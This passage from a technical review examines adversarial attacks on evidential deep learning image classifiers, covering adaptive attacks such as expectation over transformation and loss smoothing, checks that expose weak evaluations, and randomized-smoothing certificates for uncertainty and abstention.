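They also repeated the PGD test at radius 1.0 on MNIST/FashionMNIST with differential entropy, total evidence and mutual information as the rejection score. With every score, most of the other methods accepted more than half of the attacked images, and C-EDL accepted far fewer. The conflict adjustment shrinks the parameters, but evidently not enough for the distortion of differential entropy described above to cause much harm.

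### Running cost

Barker and colleagues describe C-EDL as lightweight, with negligible additional inference time. It needs no retraining, and its conflict formulas involve little arithmetic, but the model has to process T views of every input, which takes roughly T times as much computation as a single pass.

Processing the views in parallel can keep the delay small, but Barker and colleagues motivate C-EDL by the needs of small devices with limited resources, which often lack the capacity for this. They leave finding the smallest sufficient set of transformations to future work.

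S-EDL may need a hundred or more copies for a reliable median, so C-EDL needs less computation if a few views are enough. A test that gave S-EDL only that many copies could make smoothing look weaker than it is.

### Other tests in 2026

The comparison between S-EDL and C-EDL comes from experiments by C-EDL's designers, and other recent work does little to check it. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) compares a new evidential model with ordinary EDL, I-EDL and R-EDL on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not with S-EDL or C-EDL. It covers OOD detection and corrupted images, and takes its baseline results from the original articles or published models.

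Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT only with other training methods. Their coverage and error figures are also for ID images under AutoAttack, so they are not comparable with those for C-EDL. The two approaches can be combined, since S-EDL and C-EDL can run on any trained evidential model, including one produced by EV-AT.

*AEGIS* supports the broader idea that attacked images are unstable under harmless changes. It flips, warps, blurs or compresses an image, or changes its brightness, and records how often the predicted class changes and how much the network's internal features shift. An evidential classifier then uses these measurements to label the image as clean or as one of five types of attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, its AUROC was 92.1% and its accuracy was 90.7%. Unlike C-EDL, AEGIS is trained on examples of these five attack types, which gives it an advantage on them but not necessarily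 on others.

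## Which stronger attacks can still break these defences?

A perturbation computed on an undefended network may stop working when the defence rotates the image or adds noise. Another perturbation might still survive both changes. To find one, the tester needs an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence and computed through it.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial images and bypassed all ten. The detectors worked against existing attacks, so Carlini and Wagner wrote new loss functions that optimised an image both to evade the detector and to change the predicted class. Bypassing the detector based on dropout required larger perturbations. *AEGIS* remains open to the same kind of attack, because an attacker can search for images that stay stable under the changes *AEGIS* applies.

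An attack can be made stronger in five ways:

| Change to the attack | Defences it tests best | What a weaker attack can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger radius | training at a fixed radius, smoothing at a fixed noise level | protection that ends just beyond the tested radius |
| More steps and restarts | penalties that leave little evidence between classes | confident errors on the far side of that region |
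| Uncertainty in the objective | every method that relies on abstention | wrong answers that the operator would accept |
| Gradients through the defence | S-EDL and C-EDL | perturbations that survive noise and rotation |
| Search without gradients | ReLU evidence, hard votes and thresholds | errors hidden by a zero or misleading gradient |

### More distance, steps and restarts

EV-AT has passed some of these tests. Sournac and colleagues varied the L-infinity radius from 0 to 8/255 under 20-step PGD, and EV-AT had the best accuracy throughout. The method therefore also works against smaller perturbations than the standard one, but the sweep does not show how quickly protection fades at larger radii.

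Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered EV-AT's accuracy under L-infinity attack by about a quarter of a point, averaged over the four augmentations, while switching from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered it by about four points. PGD had evidently almost converged after 20 steps, but not on the most harmful perturbations available. A tester who only added steps would have wrongly concluded that the attack was as strong as possible.

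Restarts help when the outcome depends on where the search begins. If each run has a 10% chance of finding a damaging perturbation, ten independent runs find one 65% of the time, and fifty do so more than 99% of the time. Restarts matter most for models trained to be uncertain on attacked images, because the search can get stuck where confidence is low. This may explain why the best single attack run on Stutz and colleagues' SVHN model missed a large share of the model's errors.

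### A wrong class and low uncertainty at once

For a system that can abstain, the attacker wants a wrong answer that the operator accepts. One way to write this as a joint objective is

maximise J(x̃) = min(m(x̃), κ) − γ · u(x̃), subject to ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ r

where m(x̃) = max over k ≠ y of ln αₖ − ln α_y

The margin m is positive when some wrong class has more evidence than the correct class y. The cap κ stops the attack from pushing the margin further than necessary, and γ sets the weight of the uncertainty mass u. If the operator uses another score, such as differential entropy, that score should replace u. An OOD input has no correct class, so the margin drops out and the attacker only has to lower the uncertainty.

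Cross-entropy also rewards low uncertainty once the correct class has no evidence left, but within a limited radius the two objectives can lead to different perturbations. Suppose the first of three classes is correct, the operator rejects any prediction with u above 0.3, and the attacker can reach the outputs below. The last column uses κ = 0.5 and γ = 1.

| Dirichlet parameters | Predicted class | Cross-entropy | u | J |
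|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10,1,1), clean | first | 0.18 | 0.25 | −2.55 |
| (40,1,1) | first | 0.05 | 0.07 | −3.76 |
| (1,4,3) | second | 2.08 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| (3,18,1) | second | 1.99 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

An attack on cross-entropy selects (1,4,3), which gives the correct class the lowest probability, but the operator rejects it. An attack on u alone selects (40,1,1), which is more confident but still correct. Only the joint attack selects (3,18,1), a wrong answer that passes the threshold. Testing with only the first two attacks would record no accepted errors for this image, even though one is possible.

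Sournac and colleagues set a formal goal for EV-AT that is close to this objective. They want to minimise the error rate among the attacked inputs that the system accepts, while keeping the share of accepted inputs above a chosen level. Attacks that target only the label already force the older methods to reject most images. With AugMix and a tolerated risk of 5% under AutoAttack, TRADES-AWP could answer only 26% of images, IKL-AT 23% and TRADES-EMFF 18%. An attack that also made the errors look certain could reduce these shares further.

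Underconfidence attacks have a counterpart outside evidential models. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues) develops a related attack, OPSA, and builds it into a framework for adversarial training. OPSA attacks conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of classes designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. It aims to reduce the method's efficiency, meaning that the sets become larger and therefore less useful. OPSA does not target Dirichlet evidence, but it shows how an attack can target the usefulness of an uncertainty estimate instead of the label.

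### Taking gradients through noise and rotation

Each run of a noise-based defence uses different random noise, so the gradient also differs from run to run. An attacker who follows the gradient from a single run partly follows the noise. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EoT), computes the gradient over many random draws and takes the average:

ω = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ ℓᵢ(x)

where ℓᵢ is the attacker's objective under the i-th draw. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1 and the random noise in it has a standard deviation of 1. One draw gives the correct sign only 54% of the time. The average of 16 draws is correct 66% of the time, and the average of 100 draws 84%. PGD with an L-infinity limit uses only the signs, so an attack with too few draws changes many pixels in the wrong direction, and the defence looks stronger than it is.

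The median in S-EDL also makes gradient-based attacks harder. Barker and colleagues ran S-EDL with 50 noisy copies of each input, and the gradient of the median depends only on the copies whose scores fall in the middle. A tester can get a steadier attack direction by averaging the gradient of the score over all the copies, then check whether the attack succeeds against the actual median.

The noise was very weak, with a standard deviation of 0.01, or 2.6 of the 255 brightness levels. By the overlap formula given earlier, an attack of L2 radius 0.1 moves the cloud of noisy copies until it shares less than a millionth of its weight with the original cloud. In the simplified example of a thin, falsely confident layer, this noise repairs only layers up to about 0.0135 wide, and an attacker who knows about the noise can look for a wider layer.

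Yet on CIFAR-10/SVHN this weak noise removed most of the undefended model's adversarial coverage. The perturbations in that test must have been fragile, as one would expect if the attacker had computed them without the noise. The test is therefore a poor guide to how S-EDL would perform against an attacker who averages over the noise.

For C-EDL, Barker and colleagues combined rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to two pixels and noise of strength 0.01. They also tested each kind of change separately on MNIST/FashionMNIST, using two variants of the method. The table gives the range across the variants, in percent.

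| Change to the image | Strength | ID coverage | Adversarial coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.005 | 95.9–96.0 | 45.6–49.9 |
| Noise | 0.01 | 96.4–96.5 | 42.2–43.4 |
| Noise | 0.02 | 96.0–96.3 | 31.6–34.3 |
| Shift | 2 pixels | 91.8–92.8 | 8.9–11.7 |
| Rotation | 5 degrees | 95.7–96.0 | 18.6–22.5 |
| Rotation | 15 degrees | 94.3–94.8 | 4.1–6.3 |
| Rotation | 30 degrees | 84.0–87.4 | 1.0–1.5 |

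With only noise of strength 0.01, C-EDL does little better than S-EDL, whose adversarial coverage was 48.80%. This suggests that C-EDL's advantage on this pair comes mostly from its choice of copies. Doubling the noise strength lowers adversarial coverage by roughly ten points while barely reducing ID coverage, so S-EDL might also have done better with stronger noise.

Rotation spoils a perturbation by moving its pixels away from the features they were meant to affect. But rotations and shifts are linear operations on the pixel values, so gradients can pass through them. EoT is named for its use in finding perturbations that keep working when the image is transformed. Against C-EDL, the attacker would average over random rotations, shifts and noise, and include the conflict score in the objective. The perturbation would have to produce similar evidence in many views, which is harder and may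 need a larger radius. It is still unknown how much larger the radius would need to be for C-EDL, and attacks computed on a single view cannot measure this.

### How can a gradient mislead an attacker?

A defence can resist gradient attacks because no harmful perturbation exists nearby, or because the gradient does not lead to one. Only the first is robustness. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, list three known types of misleading gradient, all of which can occur in the defences discussed here:

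- Shattered gradients come from functions that jump or have no useful slope. A class vote is one example, since a small change in a copy usually leaves its vote unchanged and gives a gradient of zero.
- Stochastic gradients come from random noise or random transformations, as in S-EDL.
- Vanishing gradients are too small to follow. ReLU evidence that is zero for every class has this effect.

The remedy depends on the cause. For a vote, the tester can replace each hard decision with the underlying probability when computing the gradient. For random defences, it helps to average the gradient over several random draws. Where ReLU has set all the evidence to zero, the tester can use the raw outputs from before the ReLU, which still change with the input. The tester then has to check the resulting perturbation against the original defence, because one that works only on the modified version is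 not a successful attack.

Eustratiadis and colleagues add another type, a rough loss landscape. The gradient exists and may even be exact, but it describes only a tiny neighbourhood. The loss has many small bumps, so an attacker who follows the gradient climbs a nearby bump instead of the larger hill behind it. They found such landscapes in several defences that had already passed tests with EoT.

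### What loss smoothing adds

Loss smoothing replaces the loss at one point by its average over the surrounding points:

ℓ̃(x) = E[ℓ(x + η)], with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The attacker estimates the slope of this smoother function by drawing m points around the current image and averaging their gradients. At each step, the attacker moves the image along the averaged gradient, then returns it to the permitted region as in ordinary PGD. The extra noise is used only to choose the direction and is not part of the final image.

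EoT averages over draws of the defence's own randomness at a fixed input, so it does not help against a deterministic defence. Loss smoothing averages over neighbouring inputs and works against both random and deterministic defences. For S-EDL the two methods largely coincide, because the defence's randomness is Gaussian noise on the input, but the attacker can still add more noise to smooth over larger bumps in the loss.

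Eustratiadis and colleagues tested six defences for ordinary classifiers. PNI, L2P, SE-SNN and WCA add random noise inside the network. Anti-Adversaries adds a layer in front of the network, and k-WTA replaces ReLU with a discontinuous function. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | 10 steps, smoothed | PGD, 100 steps | 100 steps, smoothed |
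|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4 | 34.8 | 31.4 | 13.7 |
| L2P | 56.1 | 47.2 | 20.5 | 18.2 |
| SE-SNN | 39.8 | 21.3 | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| WCA | 61.7 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 37.6 |
| Anti-Adversaries | 63.2 | 43.9 | 43.6 | 25.9 |
| k-WTA | 58.0 | 33.1 | 48.2 | 30.7 |

Running an attack for more steps is not enough to test a defence. Going from 10 to 100 steps lowered WCA's accuracy by only 3.1 points, but the attack had not reached its limit, since smoothing the 100-step attack lowered accuracy by another 21 points. For L2P, the extra steps caused most of the drop in accuracy and smoothing added little. A tester cannot know in advance whether extra steps or smoothing will do more to lower a defence's accuracy.

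In a separate experiment, Eustratiadis and colleagues tested loss smoothing and EoT, alone and together, against the four random defences. The attacks used 10 steps, with 16 samples for each technique. For PNI, accuracy was 50.6% with neither, 49.1% with EoT, 48.7% with smoothing and 34.8% with both. For SE-SNN, the figures in the same order were 46.6%, 39.5%, 39.7% and 21.3%. They conclude that the two techniques complement each other.

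Some of the combined attack's gain may come from averaging more gradients, because it computes 16 × 16 = 256 gradients per step while each single technique computes 16. A run of EoT with 256 draws would separate this effect from the benefit of combining the techniques. Either way, an average over 16 gradients was far from the strongest attack available for testing a defence.

These experiments show that a defence can pass a test with EoT and still lose 20 points of accuracy to a better search. They measured accuracy on softmax classifiers, so they do not show that S-EDL or C-EDL has a rough landscape.

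### Searching without gradients

Some attacks use only the model's outputs. ZOO estimates gradients by comparing the output probabilities for slightly different inputs. AutoAttack includes an attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. If such a search finds errors where a gradient attack fails, the gradients were misleading.

If a weak gradient-free attack such as ZOO does less damage than PGD, the defence may still be less robust than PGD suggests. On CIFAR-10, k-WTA had an accuracy of 70.2% under ZOO and 58.0% under 10-step PGD, but loss smoothing reduced its accuracy under PGD to 33.1%. The other five defences also had higher accuracy under ZOO than under PGD. Eustratiadis and colleagues strengthened ZOO with the same smoothing idea, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a further 6 to 15 points.

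When an evidential model's ReLU evidence is zero, nearby inputs all give the same output, so an attack can't find a search direction from the gradient or by comparing those outputs. The search has to make larger jumps or start from several places.

### How strong were the published attacks?

The table compares the tests run on three defences. "Untested" means the reported attacks did not include the item. "Unconfirmed" means the setting is uncertain, so it should count neither for nor against the defence.

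| Feature of the attack | Median smoothing, Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) | C-EDL and S-EDL, Barker and colleagues | EV-AT, Sournac and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used to compute the attack | unconfirmed | unconfirmed, probably the undefended one | the trained EV-AT model |
| Gradient through smoothing or transformations | unconfirmed | unconfirmed, but unlikely | not applicable |
| Objective | class label or differential entropy | unconfirmed | class label |
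| PGD steps | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | 20 and 100 |
| Restarts | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| Search without gradients | unconfirmed | random noise only | yes, within AutoAttack |
| Wrong class and low uncertainty together | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | untested |

In the coverage figures discussed earlier, S-EDL and C-EDL accepted fewer attacked images than clean OOD ones on several dataset pairs, which is unlikely if the attack used to test C-EDL had targeted the defended score. Even the undefended model did so on two pairs, so the attack may have targeted something other than the rejection score, such as a classification loss.

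Barker and colleagues used clean validation images from the ID and OOD datasets to choose the rejection threshold that maximised the difference between the shares of ID and OOD images accepted. They then measured how far attacked images lay from this threshold. On MNIST/FashionMNIST, the average distance on the rejection side was 5.50 for C-EDL and 2.89 for ordinary EDL, which they interpret as much stronger rejection of attacked images. But the attack may not have tried to cross C-EDL's threshold. An adaptive attacker would use the score as a guide and stop just past the threshold.

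How strongly the positive 2021 result supports median smoothing depends on a missing detail about how Kopetzki and colleagues computed their attack gradients. If they computed them through the smoothed score, the result is evidence that smoothing removes real weaknesses. If they used the original model, part of the gain may only reflect perturbations that do not survive noise. The study's many settings do not resolve this, because repeating an attack on the original model does not adapt it to the smoothing.

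EV-AT has the best-documented test of the three. It adds no noise or transformations at prediction time, so an ordinary gradient passes through the whole defence, and testing with AutoAttack gives some protection against misleading gradients. Sournac and colleagues argue that the consistent gains under longer PGD runs and AutoAttack are unlikely to come from weakly optimised attacks. Their argument is convincing for accuracy under label attacks but less so for uncertainty, because AutoAttack reduced accuracy more while 100-step PGD did more damage to the ranking of errors, and neither was designed to find confident errors.

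The missing attack would be easy to build, because EV-AT already searches during training for the perturbation that most distorts the log-parameters. Running that search on unseen test images, with more steps and several restarts, would show how far the evidence can drift. A second run with the joint objective would measure the share of images that can be perturbed into an accepted error, which is what an operator cares about most.

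### Checks that would expose an overestimate

Several inexpensive checks can reveal that an attack is too weak:

1. Increase the radius until the attacker can replace the whole image. On MNIST/FashionMNIST, the attacker could then turn a shoe into a digit, so C-EDL's adversarial coverage should rise to at least its ID coverage of 94.18%. If the curve levels off far below that, the search is failing.
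2. Keep the clean image among the candidates. Adversarial coverage of OOD images then cannot fall below clean OOD coverage.
3. Compare one step with many. If FGSM does more damage than PGD at the same radius, the longer search has a fault. The step size times the number of steps must also be large enough to cross the permitted region.
4. Increase steps, restarts and the number of averaged gradients separately, and continue until the results stop changing. As WCA shows, a plateau in one of them says little about the others.
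5. Compute attacks through the defence and also transfer attacks from the undefended model. If the transferred attacks succeed more often, the gradients through the defence are probably misleading.
6. Test for accepted errors and for rejected correct answers, using the operator's actual score and threshold. Choose the threshold before the attack, and report the ID coverage that goes with it.
7. Count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each succeed on 20% of images, the attacker can succeed on up to 40% by choosing the better attack for each image, while the average of the two results would still be 20%.

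## What can be guaranteed, and how is the guarantee measured?

A certificate is a proof that no harmful perturbation exists within a stated radius of a given input, whatever method the attacker uses. A failed attack shows only that one search found no such perturbation. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks have often broken defences that lack such proofs.

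Attacks give an upper bound on a model's true robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. If attacks reduce a classifier's accuracy to 70% and certificates cover its correct answers on 55% of the test images, its accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between 55% and 70%. Better attacks or better proofs can narrow this range.

### From noisy votes to a certified radius

Randomised smoothing classifies an input by a vote among noisy copies of it, and comes with a certificate of robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the first tight guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Earlier guarantees always understated how robust the smoothed classifier was.

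The simplest case is a yes/no decision, such as whether u is below a threshold. Let p be the share of all possible noisy copies of x that give "yes", with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The proof uses only p and σ and assumes nothing about the network, so it has to allow for the worst arrangement of "yes" and "no" regions that is consistent with p:

1. An attack of L2 length r moves the centre of the noise cloud. Points closer to the new centre than to the old one become more likely, and points closer to the old centre become less likely. The proportional change depends only on a point's position along the direction of the attack.
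2. In the worst case, "yes" therefore covers the points whose probability falls most, or rises least, in proportion to its old value. These are all the points behind a flat border.
3. For a share p of the cloud to lie behind this border, the border must be σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 means that a normal variable has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.
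4. The attack brings the centre closer to the border by r, and the share of "yes" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
5. This share stays above one half as long as r is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. On CIFAR-10, an attack of this length could change every colour value by 2.9 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. R rises to 1.16 if 99% of the copies agree and drops to 0.13 if only 60% do.

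This is the largest radius that p alone can guarantee, because a network with a flat border would change its decision at distance R. Most networks have a more favourable border, so the smoothed decision may well survive larger attacks, but p is not enough to establish this.

With several classes, the certificate also uses the share p_B of the second most frequent class:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

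Suppose 60% of the copies vote for the leading class and 10% for each of four others. At σ = 0.5, the radius R is 0.38. Many implementations replace p_B with 1 − p_A, which is simpler but treats all the other votes as if they went to one class. This reduces the radius to 0.13.

### How far can an attack move the median?

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced median smoothing to certify object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image. The coordinates of a box's corners, like the Dirichlet strength S, are numbers with a wide range, so a vote among classes doesn't apply to them directly.

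The bound follows from the yes/no result. Pick any value y and ask of each noisy copy whether its score m is at most y. If a share p of the clean image's copies answer "yes", an attack of length at most ε leaves a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). Now choose y so that p = Φ(ε/σ). The remaining share is then at least Φ(0), or one half, so the median of the attacked image cannot exceed y. The same argument in the other direction gives a lower limit:

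clean quantile at Φ(−ε/σ) ≤ attacked median ≤ clean quantile at Φ(ε/σ)

For ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the ratio ε/σ is 0.5, and the limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles of the scores on the clean image's noisy copies.

The earlier example had nine copies with u values of 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.31, 0.34, 0.60 and 0.90. If these nine values stood for the whole distribution, an attack of length 0.25 could move the median only between 0.25 and 0.34, so a system that answers below 0.5 would still answer. At length 0.5, the limits become the 16th and 84th percentiles, and the median could reach 0.60, above the threshold. The decision is guaranteed up to a radius of 0.38, which is also the radius the yes/no formula gives for p = 7/9, the share of copies below the threshold.

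The corresponding bound for the mean depends on the smallest and largest values the score can take. With ten classes, S is at least 10; suppose the network can output at most 10,000. The nine copies have a mean S of 32.8, which an attack of length 0.25 could raise to at most about 107, equivalent to a u of 0.09. The same attack could raise the median S from 33 to at most 40. If S has no upper limit, the mean has no useful guarantee, but the median's guarantee is unaffected.

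The width of the interval depends on how closely the outputs for the noisy copies agree. Chiang and colleagues therefore put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of the detector, which needs no retraining. The proof still holds because it treats everything after the added noise as a single function. An evidential model that treats noisy images as unfamiliar could benefit in the same way. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, caution that simply stacking a diffusion denoiser and a classifier often gives poor accuracy.

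### The cost of not knowing p exactly

Nobody can run a network on every possible noisy copy, so the tester must estimate p from a sample. The tester usually draws one small sample to find the leading class and a separate, larger one to count how often the network predicts that class. The tester then uses the count to compute a lower confidence bound for p, which exceeds the true p with probability at most α, and uses the bound in the formula for R.

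The next table shows the effect when 90% of the copies agree, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| unlimited | 0.900 | 0.64 |

Jeong and Shin used 100 copies to find the class, 100,000 to certify it and an α of 0.001. At the PriorNet speed that Charpentier measured, this would take about 1.5 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image and a little over four hours for the test set of 10,000. At that α, up to ten of the 10,000 certificates could be false on average, because of unlucky draws of noise during testing that the attacker cannot influence.

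The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound for p is only 0.99993, so R cannot exceed 3.81σ. Barker and colleagues ran S-EDL with 50 copies and a σ of 0.01, which limits the L2 radius to 0.011. Using 100,000 copies would raise the limit only to 0.038. The largest attack in their PGD tests was about a hundred times the 0.011 limit, so almost none of any protection S-EDL gave in those tests was guaranteed.

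For the median, Chiang and colleagues allow for sampling error by choosing more extreme positions in the sorted list of scores. With 1,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the upper limit in the example above would move from the 692nd value to about the 737th, so the tester would use roughly the 26th and 74th percentiles.

Some methods average the class probabilities of the copies instead of counting votes. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls voting the discrete case and averaging the continuous case. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) describes a bound for averages based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample mean is likely to lie from the true mean. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this bound subtracts 0.006 from the average, so even an average probability of 1 gives a radius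 of only 2.52σ. The more exact bound for votes gives 3.81σ when every copy votes for the same class.

### Certifying whether an input is familiar

Kopetzki and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to ID and OOD decisions in the 2020 version of their study. They had trained some of the models with gradient attacks and wanted a test that did not depend on such attacks. For each model, they turned the uncertainty score into a yes/no decision by choosing the differential-entropy threshold that best separated ID from OOD validation images. They then certified these decisions on clean test images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

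An image whose smoothed decision has a certificate counts as "certified correct" if the decision is right and "certified wrong" if it is wrong. The table gives the percentage of images in each category for the evidential model, with the mean certified radius in brackets. The certified-wrong figures seem to count CIFAR-10 images that the model classifies as OOD, because they and the certified-correct figures for ID images add up to between 95% and 100% in every row.

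| Extra training data | σ | ID, certified correct | OOD, certified correct | Certified wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 53.2 (0.15) | 54.9 (0.11) | 43.0 (0.09) |
| None | 0.2 | 58.3 (0.20) | 48.1 (0.21) | 37.2 (0.15) |
| None | 0.5 | 13.1 (0.14) | 94.3 (0.59) | 82.8 (0.52) |
| Label attacks | 0.1 | 29.4 (0.12) | 96.6 (0.16) | 68.3 (0.12) |
| Label attacks | 0.2 | 84.2 (0.26) | 8.4 (0.10) | 12.9 (0.11) |
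| Label attacks | 0.5 | 2.4 (0.09) | 100.0 (0.55) | 95.6 (0.39) |
| Uncertainty attacks | 0.1 | 38.6 (0.31) | 77.9 (0.32) | 61.2 (0.33) |
| Uncertainty attacks | 0.2 | 22.6 (0.15) | 91.8 (0.21) | 73.8 (0.18) |
| Uncertainty attacks | 0.5 | 1.0 (0.11) | 99.8 (0.62) | 97.9 (0.60) |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 58.9 (0.27) | 92.9 (0.27) | 39.5 (0.22) |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 56.6 (0.45) | 74.4 (0.46) | 41.4 (0.33) |
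| Random noise | 0.5 | 63.9 (0.98) | 85.6 (0.81) | 34.2 (0.50) |

At σ = 0.5, the model trained on uncertainty attacks classifies almost every image as OOD. It is certified correct on 99.8% of the OOD images, but it also classifies 97.9% of the CIFAR-10 images as OOD, with a certificate, and only 1.0% as in-distribution. The mean radii suggest that this happens because noisy photographs and noisy house numbers receive almost the same share of OOD votes. By the formula for R, a radius of 0.62 corresponds to a vote of about 89% and a radius of 0.60 to about 88%.

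Once a threshold is applied, this small difference can decide whether every image is classified as ID or OOD. With ten classes, differential entropy cannot exceed −12.8. Suppose clean ID images score around −20 and clean OOD images around −14, so the best threshold is −17. If strong noise removes most of the evidence, both groups may score around −13.5, and every image would be classified as OOD. Raising the threshold to −13 would classify them all as ID. A threshold chosen on noisy images could not separate the groups either, because their scores overlap almost completely.

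PriorNet, trained on the same kind of attack, failed in the opposite direction. At σ = 0.5, 100% of ID images and 0% of OOD images were certified correct, and the mean radius was 1.91. This equals 3.81 × 0.5, the maximum radius for 100,000 noisy copies at α = 0.001. If Kopetzki and colleagues used these common settings, practically every noisy copy of every photograph received the same answer. The largest radius in their results therefore belongs to a detector that detected no OOD images.

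Such jumps between good ID and good OOD results occurred in every model with ordinary training or training on attacks. Training on random noise prevented them in all the models except PriorNet. A detector that always gives the same answer would average 50% across the ID and OOD certified-correct rates. At σ = 0.5, the evidential model averages 74.8% after noise training, 53.7% after ordinary training and 50.4% after training on uncertainty attacks.

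These results also apply to S-EDL with differential entropy as its score, because the median score exceeds a threshold exactly when the scores of most of the copies do. An operator who smooths an ordinary evidential model with σ = 0.5 would reject most CIFAR-10 images at this threshold. A certified radius large enough to be useful therefore seems to require a network trained on noise, or a denoiser, which weakens the case for smoothing as a fix that needs no retraining.

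### A certificate for the wrong answer

The formula for R does not use the true label, so it guarantees only that the smoothed decision will not change within the radius, whether or not that decision is correct. Kopetzki and colleagues call images with certified wrong predictions "worse than adversarial examples". These errors occur on clean images, without an attacker, and persist under every change up to the radius, whereas a small random change may undo an adversarial example.

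A mean radius can therefore mislead unless it is reported with accuracy. Jeong and Shin use two measures that combine radius and accuracy. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius larger than r. The average certified radius is the mean over all test images, counting the radius as zero for every wrong answer.

If each mean radius covers only the certified images, multiplying it by the matching share in the table gives an average radius over all images, which can be computed for both ID and OOD decisions. At σ = 0.5, the model trained on uncertainty attacks averages 0.001 on ID images and 0.62 on OOD images. The model trained on noise averages 0.63 and 0.69. The first model does nearly as well as the second on OOD images, but its ID average is so low that it would be useless in practice.

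In the 2021 version, Kopetzki and colleagues smoothed the uncertainty score itself, which allows guarantees without a fixed threshold. Chiang and colleagues' bound gives an interval for each image's median score, and the tester can combine these intervals to guarantee a minimum ranking quality. Suppose two ID images have median u values of 0.2 and 0.3, which an attack can raise to at most 0.3 and 0.45. Two OOD images have medians of 0.6 and 0.8, which it can lower to no less than 0.4 and 0.6. If the attacker perturbs only one group, every OOD image still scores above every ID image. If the attacker perturbs all four images, one of the four ID/OOD pairs can change order, so the AUROC is guaranteed to be at least 0.75.

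### Guarantees for a model that can abstain

A system that abstains can fail under attack by rejecting a good answer or accepting a bad one. Däubener and colleagues give a separate radius for each failure. Within the first radius, the smoothed model keeps its prediction and stays confident, so underconfidence attacks fail. Within the second radius, it either keeps its prediction or becomes uncertain, so no attack can make it confidently predict another class.

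Take a system that outputs a class only if more than half of the noisy copies confidently predict it, and otherwise abstains. For one image, 80% of the copies confidently predict the right class, 17% are uncertain and 3% confidently predict a wrong class. With σ = 0.5:

- The confident correct answer is safe up to 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.42.
- No confident wrong answer can win a majority below 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.97) = 0.94.

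Suppose the system could not abstain, and the uncertain copies' votes added 12 percentage points to the right class and 5 to the wrong one. The right class would then have 92% of the votes and a radius of 0.70. Abstention therefore lets an attacker block the answer at a shorter distance, but the attacker must go farther to replace it with an error.

On CIFAR-10, Däubener and colleagues found that the second radius was up to 20.93% larger than the radius of a model that cannot abstain, without any retraining. Their method accepts any score that tends to be high for wrong predictions, so u or differential entropy would qualify. The second radius limits the joint attack described earlier, in which the attacker seeks a wrong class and low uncertainty at once, but it also assumes that the first answer was right.

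### Bounds on confidence, calibration and prediction sets

Kumar and colleagues certify a smoothed classifier's confidence as well as its class. They found that the guarantee improves when the tester knows how confidence varies across the noisy copies of an input, not only its average. Suppose the average is 0.8. If the tester knows only this, an attack of length 0.25 with σ = 0.5 might lower it to Φ(0.84 − 0.5), or 0.63. If the tester also knows that every possible copy has a confidence of exactly 0.8, the average cannot change, because adding noise to the attacked image produces the same possible copies with different probabilities. In practice, the tester estimates the distribution of confidences from a sample of copies and bounds the share of copies with confidence above each of several levels.

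A guarantee for calibration has to cover a whole set of images. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) starts from two certificates for each image, one guaranteeing that the predicted class stays the same and one bounding the confidence. Suppose a model makes four predictions with a confidence of 0.8 and three of them are right, so its calibration error is 0.05. If an attack can move each confidence by up to 0.1, it could raise all four to 0.9, for an error of 0.15. It could also lower the three correct predictions to 0.7 and raise the wrong one to 0.9. If these values fall into different confidence bins, the error is 0.45, although no predicted class has changed. Certifying calibration therefore requires a search over all combinations of permitted confidences.

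Interval bounds don't require random noise. The tester replaces each input value with a range and computes the range of possible outputs layer by layer. If a unit computes ReLU(2a − 3b + 1), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.9 and 1.9. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) used interval bounds to limit a classifier's confidence around OOD inputs. On an evidential model, the same calculation would bound u. If each of ten classes has at most 0.5 evidence everywhere within the radius, S is at most 15 and u is at least 10/15, or about 0.67.

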